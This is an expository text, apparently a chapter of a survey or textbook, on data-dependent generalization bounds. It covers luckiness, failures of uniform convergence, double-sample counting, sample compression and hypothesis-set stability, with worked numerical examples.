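In *Structural risk minimization over data-dependent hierarchies* (Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett and colleagues, 1998), the sample S determines both the hierarchy of sets and the choice from it. The main example is the margin, the distance from a linear classifier's boundary to the nearest training input when every training input is on the correct side. The set of all linear classifiers with margin at least 0.3 on S, for example, changes with S. Margins matter because support vector machines choose the boundary with the largest margin, often in a feature space with so many dimensions that the ordinary VC bound is useless.

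For inputs of norm at most 1, a margin of γ can replace a VC dimension of 1/γ² in the bound, with an extra factor of log₂(32m), as *Algorithmic Luckiness* (Herbrich and Williamson, 2002) summarises the result. A margin of 0.31 therefore replaces a VC dimension of about 10, however many features there are, though the extra factor is 18 for m = 10,000. *PAC-Bayes & Margins* later removed a factor of log(m)² from the required sample size and reduced the constants to 9 or 18, from 1,000 in an earlier bound. The fixed list of norms above already covers this case, because a predictor of norm 3.2 with zero loss on every training example has a margin of at least 1/3.2, or 0.31.

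Shawe-Taylor and colleagues then developed a general theory based on luckiness functions. A luckiness function assigns a number to each pair of hypothesis and sample, and a high number means the sample happens to be easy for that hypothesis. The margin is one such function. Another is the VC dimension measured on the sample, where low values count as lucky. For example, if 50-dimensional inputs all happen to lie in a plane, linear classifiers can label at most three of them in every possible way, and the learner should benefit from that.

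S may look easy only because the hypothesis was fitted to it. The theory therefore requires a smallness condition. For any hypothesis h, the condition concerns the number of labellings of the double sample that hypotheses at least as lucky as h on that double sample can produce. With high probability, this number must be at most some function of h's luckiness on the first half alone. This bound then replaces the number of labellings in the VC argument.

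A bad luckiness function shows what the condition excludes. Suppose the hypotheses are all possible outputs of the memorising rule, and a classifier's luckiness is the share of the sample on which it outputs 1. The classifier that memorises S has the highest possible luckiness on S, but it outputs 1 on only half of the double sample. So does every classifier that stores a different m of the 2m inputs, and there are as many of these classifiers as there are ways to split the double sample in half. Perfect luckiness on the first half therefore does not usefully limit how many classifiers must be counted. The resulting bound is vacuous, which is correct for a rule that only memorises.

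Herbrich and Williamson extend luckiness from hypotheses to algorithms, so that it depends on the learning algorithm A and the sample. They permute the double sample, rerun A on the new first half each time, and keep only the outputs from permutations that don't reduce the luckiness. If 2^d predictors are enough to approximate all those outputs on the double sample to within a small tolerance, the gap is of order √((d + ln(1/δ))/m) plus a multiple of the tolerance. With zero training error and a 0-or-1 loss, it is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/m. The original luckiness theory covered only the zero-error case. For the support vector machine, Herbrich and Williamson obtain a bound that combines the margin, the number of examples the solution relies on, and how tightly the inputs cluster. *Data-Dependent Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Philips, 2005) later treated both kinds of luckiness as cases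 of a single theory of random hypothesis sets.

In either version, the smallness condition is hard to verify because it concerns data that the engineer doesn't have. The luckiness is computed from S, but the count depends on the ghost sample and, in the second version, on everything the algorithm would have produced on mixtures of the two. The condition must also hold for every distribution, so someone has to prove it for each luckiness function. Herbrich and Williamson remark that the original theory requires even more than theirs, because one must also control how much the luckiness varies between samples. An engineer can use the margin because others have already proved what is needed for it, but no such proof exists for a measure of simplicity that someone invents after looking at the trained model.

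### Doing without weights

Pour and Ben-David (2025), in *A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes*, object that structural risk minimization may fail to select the best set on the list if that set has a tiny weight. They construct a list in which the kth set has VC dimension k, and show that for every sample size there is a distribution on which structural risk minimization outputs a classifier with risk ½, while their own learner's risk shrinks towards 0 as the sample grows.

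They replace the weights with a count of how many sets in the collection are distinguishable on a sample. Two sets count as the same if they allow the same labellings of every subset of the sample. For a hierarchical clustering of the inputs, where each level defines a hypothesis set that respects its clusters, at most m sets are distinguishable on m points, even if the hierarchy has a million levels. With τ for the largest such count on 2m points, the learner's risk exceeds the lowest risk in any set H of the collection by at most order

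√( ((VC(H) + ln τ) ln²(m) + ln(1/δ)) / m ).

This makes larger collections learnable, including uncountable ones, but it doesn't much help an engineer who needs a guarantee for an existing pipeline. The collection still has to be fixed in advance. The theorem applies only to a special learner, which trains on many subsets of the sample, combines predictors by majority vote and tests them on the examples left out, so it doesn't cover a filter trained in the ordinary way. The bound is also large. For the clustering example with m = 1,000 and a set of VC dimension 10, the expression is 0.92 before its unspecified constant is included. In the example against structural risk minimization, the method picks a poor classifier, but its bound is still valid, since it correctly allows for a high risk.

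### When no fixed set is small enough

Norm-based bounds work when the learned norm stays moderate as the sample grows, but with neural networks it may not. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, updating the weights after every example. As the sample size m increased, the test error fell roughly like m^(−0.43), but the norms grew so fast that two well-known bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

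To find out how much a smaller, better-chosen set could help, Nagarajan and Kolter consider an analyst who knows the distribution and the algorithm. The analyst may discard any collection of samples with total probability δ, and needs to cover only the predictors that the algorithm outputs on the remaining samples. The tightest uniform two-sided bound possible with a set fixed in advance is then the smallest ε such that each of these predictors has an error on every remaining sample that is within ε of its risk.

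The theorem concerns a linear classifier on inputs with two parts. The first part is 2yu, where y is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m, so it reveals the label exactly. The second part is pure noise in D dimensions, with an average squared length of 32. The algorithm starts from zero and takes one gradient step, which gives weights 2mu on the first part and Σ y_i x_i on the second, where x_i is the noise in the ith example.

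This classifier can be good even though no fixed hypothesis set works for it. Its score on an example is its output multiplied by the correct label, so a positive score means the prediction is correct.

| Input | From the first part | From the noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| New example, D = 1,000m | 4 | about 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

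The classifier is right on its training sample S and on nearly all new examples, but it is wrong on every example of S′, the sample obtained from S by reversing the noise. Since the noise is symmetric, S′ is as probable as S. Suppose the analyst discards samples with total probability at most ¼. The samples whose reversed versions were discarded also have total probability at most ¼, so with probability at least ½, a sample and its reversed version both remain. The fixed set must then contain a classifier whose risk is near 0 but whose error on one of the remaining samples is 1. Precisely, if δ ≤ ¼ and D is large enough compared with m, the true gap is at most ε with probability 1 − δ, while the tightest uniform bound is at least 1 − ε.

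Nagarajan and Kolter prove a similar result for an infinitely wide network with exponential activations and frozen hidden weights. For an ordinary two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units, they rely on an experiment in which the network learned to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. They moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which produced a sample with the same distribution as the original. The trained network misclassified every point in this new sample, even though its test error kept falling as m grew.

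These are existence results for particular distributions and algorithms. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general behave this way, and they leave open whether uniform bounds could work for training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. The theorem is also about two-sided bounds, and the failure here is in the harmless direction, since the classifier's error on S′ is much higher than its risk. A bound on risk minus training error alone could be small, because every classifier in the analyst's set has a low risk, but proving it would require already knowing those risks. The Rademacher bound is large even for this one-sided gap, because 2 Rad_m(H) limits the average gap in both directions and so must be close to 1 for the set of all possible outputs.

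Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that no fixed set containing the learned predictor will do in such cases, and prove the same failure for linear regression with more features than examples. Their reply is to apply the uniform bound to a substitute predictor Q. On average, the gap of the learned predictor h_S splits exactly into three parts:

[R(h_S) − R(Q)] + [R(Q) − R̂_S(Q)] + [R̂_S(Q) − R̂_S(h_S)].

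If Q depends less on the sample than h_S does, its possible values may form a set with a small uniform bound, which then bounds the middle part. The other two parts need separate arguments.

In Negrea and colleagues' main example, the inputs are strings of bits, and the learned classifier errs only on the training inputs with every bit flipped. It fits the training sample perfectly and its risk is tiny, but it misclassifies every example in a sample made of the flipped inputs. No fixed hypothesis set can therefore give a useful uniform bound, as with the reversed noise. To construct the substitute, they discard the first k bits of each training input and average over random replacements, which leaves the average risk unchanged and hardly raises the training error. With 50 bits and 1,000 examples, discarding 20 bits gives a bound of 0.009 on the average gap, but discarding only ten gives 10.3,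 which is vacuous.

For linear regression, the substitute is the predictor that the same method would have fitted to noiseless labels. The uniform bound accounts for only part of the gap in this case, and the rest does not vanish as the sample grows. Nagarajan and Kolter had noted something similar in their own example. Deleting the noise weights there leaves a simple classifier with a good bound, but no uniform argument can extend that bound to the original classifier.

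The reply shows that uniform convergence can still be used to explain why a known algorithm works on a known distribution. An engineer can't use it to certify a trained model, because constructing the substitutes requires information that a training sample doesn't contain, such as noise-free labels, and the resulting bounds hold only on average over samples.

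## Counting the hypotheses reachable from a double sample

The union of H_S over all possible samples makes the VC and Rademacher proofs valid again, but it is larger than necessary. If we fix the 2m examples of the double sample, the learner can receive only m of them, so only hypothesis sets built from subsamples of size m can occur. Their union, H_{S,T}, is the same for every split of the double sample, so the rest of each proof applies to it.

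Restricting the count to hypotheses reachable from a double sample can reduce it greatly. Suppose the weights of a spam filter are the features of one spam message in S minus those of one non-spam message in S, and the threshold can be any number. If messages can have any feature values, the union over all samples contains essentially every linear filter, and with m = 1,000 and 200 features the VC bound is vacuous. But a double sample of 2,000 messages contains at most 1,000,000 pairs of a spam and a non-spam message. The filters built from one pair differ only in their threshold, so they can label the 2,000 messages in at most 2,001 ways. The total is therefore at most about two billion labellings, however many features there are.

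### Counting classifiers and labellings

This idea goes back to Gat (2001), in *A Learning Generalization Bound with an Application to Sparse-Representation Classifiers*. Let c be the largest number of different classifiers that the learner can output from the size-m subsamples of any one double sample. Then

P[R(h_S) − R̂_S(h_S) > ε] < 2c e^(−(mε² − 2ε)).

The proof first compares the ghost error with the risk. The probability that the number of ghost errors falls more than one below its mean is less than 1/2, so the ghost error is at least R(h_S) − 1/m with probability at least 1/2. This accounts for the factor 2 and the term 2ε. For a fixed classifier, the ghost error exceeds the training error by more than ε in at most a fraction e^(−mε²) of the splits, and a union bound over the c classifiers completes the proof. The VC inequality given earlier had mε²/8 in the exponent because its ghost-sample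 step replaced ε with ε/2.

Gat also covers learners that first build a set of classifiers from S and then pick the one with the lowest training error. Here c is the number of classifiers in H_{S,T}. For 0-or-1 losses, only the labels on the double sample matter, so the same proof works if c is the number of labellings instead. With the two billion labellings above, m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound adds 0.159 to the training error.

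For the memorising rule, c is about 2 × 10^600, one classifier for each split. The bound adds 1.18 and is vacuous.

Gat's main application is the perceptron, which starts with zero weights and corrects them by adding or subtracting a training input whenever it misclassifies one. If all inputs have norm at most 1 and some linear classifier separates the sample with margin γ, the perceptron makes at most 1/γ² corrections. A classifier that results from r corrections depends on only r examples, so a double sample yields at most (2m)^r such classifiers. If m = 10,000 and the margin is fixed in advance at 0.31, r is at most 10 and the bound adds 0.102. If the engineer instead learns the margin from the data, dividing δ among the m possible values of r raises this to 0.107.

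Cannon and colleagues turned the idea into a general extension of VC theory for learners that minimise the training error within H_S. They also extended structural risk minimisation to data-dependent hierarchies and used the theory to study how much accuracy a designer gives up for faster computation.

### The size of the ghost sample

The ghost sample exists only in the proof, so it need not have m examples. With a single ghost example, the double sample has m + 1 subsamples of size m, each differing from S in at most one example, so H_{S,T} is small. But one example gives a very poor estimate of the risk. A larger ghost sample gives a better estimate but makes more hypothesis sets possible. Gat's theorem uses n = m ghost examples, and Cannon and colleagues allow any n.

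Foster and colleagues replace the labelling count with a Rademacher complexity, which also works for losses other than 0 or 1. Let U be a double sample of m + n examples, and let H_U be the union of the hypothesis sets built from its subsamples of size m. Each example receives an independent random weight σ_i, which is (m+n)/n with probability n/(m+n) and −(m+n)/m otherwise. The *transductive Rademacher complexity* is

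Rad_U = E_σ [ sup over h in H_U of (1/(m+n)) Σ σ_i L(h, z_i) ].

A positive weight assigns the example to the ghost sample and a negative one to the training sample. If exactly n weights are positive, the sum equals R̂_T(h) − R̂_S(h). Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H_S satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + 2 max_U Rad_U + 3√((1/m + 1/n) ln(2/δ)) + 2√((1/m + 1/n)³ mn).

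The proof can use a form of McDiarmid's inequality for random splits, because moving an example from one part to the other no longer changes the hypothesis set and changes the difference between ghost and training error by at most 1/m + 1/n. The last term in the bound covers the cases where the number of positive random weights is not exactly n.

For m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the two terms without the complexity add up as follows.

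| Ghost examples n | Added besides the complexity |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.61 (vacuous) |
| 1,000 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 0.138 |
| 100,000 | 0.133 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.261 |

These terms reach a minimum of about 0.120 near n = 30,000, where the ghost sample is somewhat larger than the training sample. The complexity grows with n, which lowers the best n, but sometimes only slightly. If 20 training examples determine the predictor, the logarithm of the number of possible predictors rises only from 142 to 234 between the first row and the last.

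These terms loosen the theorem's bound even when the complexity is 0, as it is for a single predictor fixed in advance. In that case, with n = m, the theorem adds 0.138, whereas Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.012.

### Exchanging examples only within pairs

Sachs and colleagues make the union smaller for learners that output a single hypothesis h_S. The swapping step in the Rademacher proof only ever exchanges z_i with its own partner t_i, so it never produces a training sample that contains both. They therefore define

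Ĥ = { output of the learner on S_σ : σ any pattern of m signs },

where S_σ takes z_i for a plus and t_i for a minus. The *algorithm-dependent Rademacher complexity* is the ordinary Rademacher complexity of Ĥ on S. For m = 1,000, Ĥ contains at most 2^1000, or about 10^301, hypotheses, compared with 2 × 10^600 when any subsample is allowed. Sachs and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear how much the smaller set gains in general.

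Their key lemma bounds the average gap:

E[R(h_S) − R̂_S(h_S)] ≤ 2 E[Rad_S(Ĥ)].

For each pattern of signs, the learner trained on S_σ outputs a member of Ĥ, and Ĥ doesn't depend on the signs. We can therefore replace the output with the worst member of Ĥ and treat Ĥ as a fixed set for the rest of the proof.

The memorising rule can be used to check the bound. For any pattern of random signs on the training inputs, Ĥ contains a classifier learned from the sample in which t_i replaces z_i exactly where the sign is plus. That classifier has loss 1 on the inputs with a plus sign and 0 on the others, so no classifier could match the signs better. On average, half the signs are plus, so the complexity is ½ and the bound on the average gap is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the true gap.

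The bound is now also correct for the harmless variant, which answers 0 only at points exactly 0.001 to the right of a training input. With probability 1, no two inputs in the double sample are exactly 0.001 apart, so every member of Ĥ has loss 0 on the whole double sample and the bound is 0. Foster and colleagues' theorem doesn't distinguish these two rules, because its maximum over U includes double samples made of pairs exactly 0.001 apart, even though such samples have probability 0.

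But the lemma is loose for the learner that memorises only when an even number of training inputs are below ½. Its average gap is ½, while the bound is still close to 1. If the most damaging exchange leaves an odd number below ½, undoing the exchange in one suitable pair makes the number even, with a loss of only 1/m. The supremum depends only on the samples on which the learner memorises, even though they make up only half of the total.

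The high-probability version states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h_S) ≤ R̂_S(h_S) + 4 ess sup Rad_S(Ĥ) + √(8 ln(2/δ) / m),

where "ess sup" means the largest value apart from cases of probability 0. For the memorising rule this adds more than 2. When the learner picks from a fixed set H, Ĥ is part of H, so its complexity is never higher than that of H. For randomized algorithms, one applies the result separately for each random seed.

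Sachs and colleagues use the lemma to analyse stochastic gradient descent on strongly convex, smooth losses. With a suitable step size, each step multiplies the distance between any two weight vectors by at most ρ < 1, so, up to a small error, the output depends only on the last q steps. Each of these steps used either a training example or its ghost partner, so 2^q outputs are enough to represent all of Ĥ. With m = 10,000, δ = 0.05, ρ = 0.9, weights in a region of diameter 1 and a loss that changes no faster than the weights, q is 94 and the bound adds 0.377, regardless of the number of weights or steps. They note that a stability argument gives a better bound if training comes close to the minimum of the training loss.

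### Predictors that a few examples determine

Some learners' outputs depend on only a few training examples. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes one such learner, which draws the smallest upright rectangle around the positive examples in the plane. At most four examples, one for each side, determine the rectangle. Littlestone and Warmuth introduced the theory of such learners, called sample compression, in 1986.

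Suppose that 20 of 10,000 training examples determine a predictor, in the sense that a fixed procedure could rebuild it from those 20 alone. For any 20 positions chosen in advance, the rebuilt predictor is independent of the other 9,980 examples, so they can serve as test data and Hoeffding's inequality applies. The learner chooses the positions after seeing the sample, so a union bound has to cover every possible choice. There are at most (em/k)^k ways to choose up to k of m examples, the estimate used in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026). With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk is therefore at most the error on the other m − k examples plus

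√( (k ln(em/k) + ln(1/δ)) / (2(m − k)) ),

which is 0.086 for k = 20, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. If the predictor makes no errors on the other examples, its risk is at most 0.015.

In this argument, the unused training examples replace the ghost sample. The double-sample bounds also apply to this predictor, but they are much looser.

| Analysis | Added to the error |
|---|---|
| Direct compression argument | 0.086 |
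| Gat | 0.143 |
| Foster and colleagues, with n = m | 0.39 |
| Sachs and colleagues, high-probability version | 0.41 |

The first row adds to the error on the other 9,980 examples and the rest add to the ordinary training error, but with only 20 examples left out the two errors are nearly equal. (Conditional mutual information, covered later, is at most k log(2m) for such a predictor, according to *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025).)

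The engineer usually doesn't know k in advance. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) gives a version that holds for all values of k at once. For m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this version adds the following.

| Examples that determine the predictor | Added to the error on the others |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.052 |
| 20 | 0.089 |
| 100 | 0.170 |
| 500 | 0.325 |
| 1,000 | 0.426 |
| 5,000 | 0.834 |

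The memorising rule needs all m examples, which leaves none to test it on.

Bazinet and colleagues list support vector machines, perceptrons and decision trees among the learners that fit this framework, but preprocessing can disqualify them. A support vector machine with 20 support vectors doesn't qualify if its features were standardised using all 10,000 examples, because the 20 alone are not enough to rebuild the classifier. One remedy is to round the means and standard deviations and count them as extra information. Ten features have 20 such numbers, which take 100 bits at five bits each. This multiplies the number of possible predictors by 2^100 and raises the bound from 0.086 to 0.104. The bound holds only if the deployed classifier uses the rounded values.

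The same argument works when a few examples determine the hypothesis set instead of the predictor. Suppose an engineer picks 20 of the 10,000 messages in any way, describes every message by its similarity to those 20, and fits a linear filter to the similarities. For each choice of 20 messages, the hypothesis set has VC dimension 21 and doesn't depend on the rest of the sample. The VC bound on the other 9,980 messages adds 0.174 and the choice of messages adds 0.086, which totals 0.260. This bound holds even if the engineer fits the weights on all 10,000 messages.

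A large neural network usually depends on every training example, so Bazinet and colleagues train a second, compressible predictor to imitate it. The network can be wrong only where the imitation is wrong or the two disagree, and measuring disagreement requires fresh inputs but no labels. For example, suppose 20 examples determine the imitation, which errs on 5% of the others and disagrees with the network on 3% of 2,000 unlabelled inputs. The imitation's risk is at most 0.139 and the disagreement rate at most 0.057, so the network's risk is at most 0.196. Each of the first two bounds may fail with probability 0.05, so the third holds with 90% confidence, however the network depends on the training sample.

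Floyd and Warmuth conjectured in 1995 that for every class of VC dimension d, a number of examples proportional to d is enough to rebuild a classifier that fits the whole sample. The previous best general result, from 2016, needed a number exponential in d. Cai and colleagues reduced this to the order of d² log² d examples, plus some extra bits. A multi-agent AI system found the proof. According to *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* (2026), the linear conjecture remains open. The new scheme outputs a weighted vote of many classifiers, so it doesn't certify the predictor that an existing pipeline produced.

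### Predictors built from all the training points

Counting can also work when the predictor uses every training example. Foster and colleagues consider linear predictors whose weight vector is a combination Σ α_j x_j of the training inputs, with Σ |α_j| at most Λ. They use the complexity mentioned earlier, for which the learner rebuilds its hypothesis set after each pattern of exchanges. If every input in the double sample has norm at most r, this complexity is at most

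Λ r² √( 2 ln(4m) / m ).

A predictor can match a pattern of signs as well as possible by putting all its weight, positive or negative, on one training input. The double sample contains at most 2m inputs, so there are at most 4m such predictors to consider, whichever examples the learner received. With m = 10,000 and Λ = r = 1, the complexity is at most 0.046. For a 1-Lipschitz loss, the average gap is at most twice that, or 0.092.

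For ordinary linear predictors, the earlier argument for norm-limited predictors gives a smaller bound than counting. Every such weight vector has norm at most Λr, so the bound is Λr²/√m, which is 0.010 here. Counting is more useful when the predictor has the form Σ α_j s(x_j, x), where s is a similarity measure with values between −1 and 1. It still gives 0.046, even if s is not a kernel and the norm argument therefore doesn't apply.

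### What the union leaves out

An engineer can't compute these complexities by brute force. Even with 20 training examples, Ĥ contains the results of about a million training runs, which would take two years at one minute each. With 1,000 examples, it would take 2^1000 runs. Sampling the exchanges at random doesn't help, because it can only underestimate the supremum. The high-probability bounds also require the worst double sample, not the one the engineer has. In practice, someone has to prove an upper bound from the structure of the learner, as in the compression and gradient descent examples.

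Foster and colleagues point out another weakness of these bounds, which is that they don't account for how little the hypothesis set may change between similar samples. Suppose a filter flags every message longer than the average message in S, and lengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With m = 1,000, this average is within 0.02 of 0.5 for about 97% of samples. But H_{S,T} contains the thresholds from every 1,000-message subsample of the double sample, including the 1,000 shortest messages and the 1,000 longest, so its thresholds range from about 0.25 to 0.75. Exchanging messages only within pairs narrows the range to between about 0.33 and 0.67.

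Almost every subsample has a different average, so there are about 2 × 10^600 classifiers to count, as many as for the memorising rule, and the bound is vacuous. Counting labellings gives a much better bound, because a threshold can divide 2,000 messages in only 2,001 ways. The bound then adds 0.107, compared with 0.039 for a threshold fixed in advance at 0.5. Neither count uses the fact that replacing one message moves the threshold by at most 0.001.

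## Measuring how far the hypothesis set moves when one example changes

Foster and colleagues use the similarity between hypothesis sets from similar samples by measuring how far the set can move when one training example changes. The bound in their main theorem grows with both this movement and the complexity of the set. The theorem includes the classical Rademacher bound and the known stability bounds for single predictors as special cases.

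### Stable sets and stable outputs

A family of data-dependent hypothesis sets has *hypothesis set stability* β if, for any two samples S and S′ of size m that differ in one example,

for every h in H_S there is an h′ in H_S′ with |L(h, z) − L(h′, z)| ≤ β for every z.

The partner h′ can depend on h and on both samples, but the same partner must work for every possible example z. The condition applies to all pairs of samples, however improbable.

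Uniform stability applies the same condition to the learner's final output: the losses of h_S and h_S′ must differ by at most β on every example. Suppose a fixed set contains two filters, one that flags every message and one that flags none, and the learner picks the one with fewer training errors. If spam makes up almost exactly half of the sample, replacing one message can switch the pick, which changes the loss on every message. The learner's uniform stability parameter is therefore 1, the worst possible value, even though the hypothesis set never changes and so has a β of 0. Kutin and Niyogi (2002), in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*, show that minimising the training error over any finite set of classifiers has the same problem, unless the learner always outputs the same classifier.

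A set can also move slightly while the pick within it jumps. Let s be any measure of similarity with values between −1 and 1, label spam +1 and other messages −1, and let

v_S(x) = (1/m) Σ y_j s(x_j, x)

be the average vote of the training messages on a message x. The hypothesis set contains all scores w·v_S(x) + b with w and b between −1 and 1. Replacing one training message changes v_S(x) by at most 2/m. Each hypothesis has as its partner the one with the same w and b, so β = 2/m for any loss that changes no faster than the score. The engineer can choose w and b by any method, however erratic, without affecting β.

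Published stability parameters need checking before use because definitions differ. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) defines uniform stability by removing an example, while the definition used here replaces one. A learner with parameter β under the removal definition can have parameter 2β under the replacement definition.

Neither kind of stability is useful with a 0-or-1 loss. Two such losses differ by 0 or 1, so if β is below 1, partners must agree on every point. Kutin and Niyogi note that a learner with two-valued outputs must then return the same classifier for every sample. By the same argument, a family of classifier sets with β below 1 must be a single fixed set. The filter that flags messages longer than the sample average has β = 1, because moving the threshold by even 0.001 changes the labels of messages with lengths between the old and new thresholds.

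Bousquet and Elisseeff avoid this problem by analysing the real-valued score behind a classifier. The 1-Lipschitz loss introduced earlier for norm-limited predictors works here, and a bound on it also bounds the error rate.

Requiring only that the risk barely moves does not guarantee a small gap, as Kutin and Niyogi show using a close relative of the memorising rule. The memorising rule itself has risk 1 on every sample, so its risk is perfectly stable.

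### The complexity and diameter of a moving set

As before, S_σ is the sample that takes z_i from S when σ_i is plus and t_i from the ghost sample T when it is minus. Foster and colleagues define the complexity of the family as

Rad◇ = E_S,T,σ [ sup over h in H_{S_σ} of (1/m) Σ σ_i L(h, t_i) ].

The only change from the ordinary definition is that the hypothesis set now depends on the signs. When each set has one member, 2 Rad◇ is exactly the average gap between risk and training error. If σ_i is plus, t_i is new to the learner, so its average loss is the average risk. If σ_i is minus, t_i is a training example, so its average loss is the average training error. Each sign occurs half the time, so Rad◇ is half the average gap. The average gap is 1 for the memorising rule and ½ for the learner that memorises on every other count.

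For larger sets, one usually needs an upper bound on Rad◇. Every H_{S_σ} lies in the union H_{S,T}, so Rad◇ is at most the average ordinary complexity of that union, measured on T. Foster and colleagues switch to the union before they pass from losses to scores, because the standard lemma for the second step assumes a set that does not depend on the signs. For the similarity scores with m = 10,000, the votes contribute at most 0.046 by the earlier count of training points, and the offset b adds at most 0.010, so Rad◇ is at most 0.056.

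The *diameter* Δ of the family measures how much the members of one set disagree on the training examples:

Δ = sup over S of E_{z in S} [ sup over h, h′ in H_S of (L(h′, z) − L(h, z)) ].

The average diameter Δ_avg replaces the supremum over S with an average. The max-diameter Δ_max uses the largest value over z in S instead of the average.

*Cross-validation stability* χ compares hypotheses that had access to an example with hypotheses that did not. Let S′ be S with a randomly chosen example z replaced by a new one. Then

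χ = sup over S of E [ sup over h in H_S and h′ in H_S′ of (L(h′, z) − L(h, z)) ],

and χ_avg is the version averaged over S. It follows that χ ≤ Δ + β, because any h′ in H_S′ has a partner in H_S whose loss on z is within β, and that partner's loss exceeds the loss of h by at most the diameter term. For one-member sets Δ is 0, so χ is at most β.

A hypothesis set with a large diameter can still have low complexity. For example, a set of two filters, one that flags every message and one that flags none, has diameter 1 because the filters disagree on every message, but with 10,000 examples its Rademacher complexity is about 0.004.

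### The three bounds

Foster and colleagues prove that, for a β-stable family, each of the following bounds on R(h) − R̂_S(h) holds for all h in H_S at once, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The McDiarmid bound: min{2 Rad◇, χ_avg} + (1 + 2βm) √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

The square-root bound: √e χ + 4 √((1/m + 2β) ln(6/δ))

The linear bound: 48 (3β + Δ_max) ln(m) ln(5m³/δ) + √((4/m) ln(4/δ))

None of these expressions depends on the sample, so an engineer can evaluate all three and quote the smallest without dividing δ among them.

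For the similarity scores, with m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the McDiarmid bound is 2 × 0.056 + 5 × 0.0122 = 0.173. The double-sample theorem, which doesn't use stability, gives 0.217 for the same sets. Stability doesn't always help. If the filter based on average length uses the score 4(x − average), then β = 4/m, and with 1,000 messages the McDiarmid bound is 0.352. Counting labellings gave 0.107 for the same filter with a hard threshold.

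Only the McDiarmid bound is informative when the members of a set disagree widely, because the square-root and linear bounds both contain a diameter or a quantity that grows with it. Foster and colleagues also expect the McDiarmid bound to be the tightest in most cases. At δ = 0.05, it is smaller than the square-root bound whenever β is below about 25/m. This holds even if only the diameter can be bounded, because χ_avg can replace the complexity in the McDiarmid bound. The square-root bound is smaller for less stable families whose members nearly agree on the training examples.

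The linear bound has the best dependence on β as m grows, but it requires the members of the hypothesis set to nearly agree on every training example, and its constants are very large. If β = 1/√m and Δ_max = 0, the bound drops below 1 only when m reaches about 85 billion.

### Proof of the McDiarmid bound

Let Φ(S) be the largest gap in H_S, and let S′ differ from S in one example. As shown earlier, replacing S with S′ while keeping the hypothesis set fixed changes the largest gap by at most 1/m.

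Stability limits the further change that comes from replacing the set. Take the h in H_S with the largest value of R(h) − R̂_S′(h), or one arbitrarily close to it, and let h′ be its partner in H_S′. The two losses differ by at most β on every point, so the risks differ by at most β, and so do the errors on S′. Hence

R(h) − R̂_S′(h) ≤ R(h′) − R̂_S′(h′) + 2β ≤ Φ(S′) + 2β.

Replacing one example therefore changes Φ by at most 1/m + 2β, so McDiarmid's inequality adds to the average

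(1/m + 2β) √(m ln(1/δ) / 2) = (1 + 2βm) √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

It remains to bound the average of Φ. The ghost-sample step, followed by random exchanges after which the learner rebuilds its set, gives

E[Φ(S)] ≤ E_S,T,σ [ sup over h in H_{S_σ} of (1/m) Σ σ_i (L(h, t_i) − L(h, z_i)) ].

Splitting the supremum gives one part with the ghost examples and one with the training examples. The ghost part is Rad◇ by definition. Swapping the names of S and T and flipping every sign leaves S_σ unchanged and turns the training part into the ghost part, so the training part also equals Rad◇. The two parts add up to 2 Rad◇, and the argument doesn't use β. Stability only ensures that the gap on the actual sample is close to the average.

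A separate argument bounds the average gap by χ_avg. Let h_S be the member of H_S with the largest gap. Since a training example z and a new example are interchangeable, the average risk of h_S equals the average loss on z of the hypothesis chosen after replacing z with the new example. Bousquet and Elisseeff use this identity for algorithms that output a single hypothesis. The average gap is then the average difference in loss on z between a hypothesis chosen without z and one chosen with it, which is at most χ_avg.

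If H_S is the same set H for every sample, then β = 0 and Rad◇ = Rad_m(H), so the bound reduces to the textbook bound with the same constants.

### Learners with β of order 1/√m

The stability term in the McDiarmid bound is about 2β√m, apart from a factor that depends on δ. It shrinks as the sample size m grows only if β falls faster than 1/√m. If β = 1/m, adding the stability term triples the usual confidence term. If β = 1/√m, the stability term stays at about 2.45 for δ = 0.05, so the bound is vacuous for every sample size.

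Important learners fall into this range. *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019) gives a uniform stability of 4/(λm) for minimising a strongly convex training loss under standard conditions, where λ measures the curvature from the regulariser. More regularisation makes the learner more stable but worsens its fit. The best compromise has λ of order 1/√m, which makes β of order 1/√m too. For several of these problems, bounds based on uniform convergence are worse than stability bounds by a factor of order √d, where d is the number of parameters, so a better stability bound was worth looking for.

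McDiarmid's inequality gives a loose bound here because it allows for many small changes all pushing the gap in the same direction. Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, replaced the dependence on β√m with one on √β. Foster and colleagues extended this argument to hypothesis sets to get the square-root bound.

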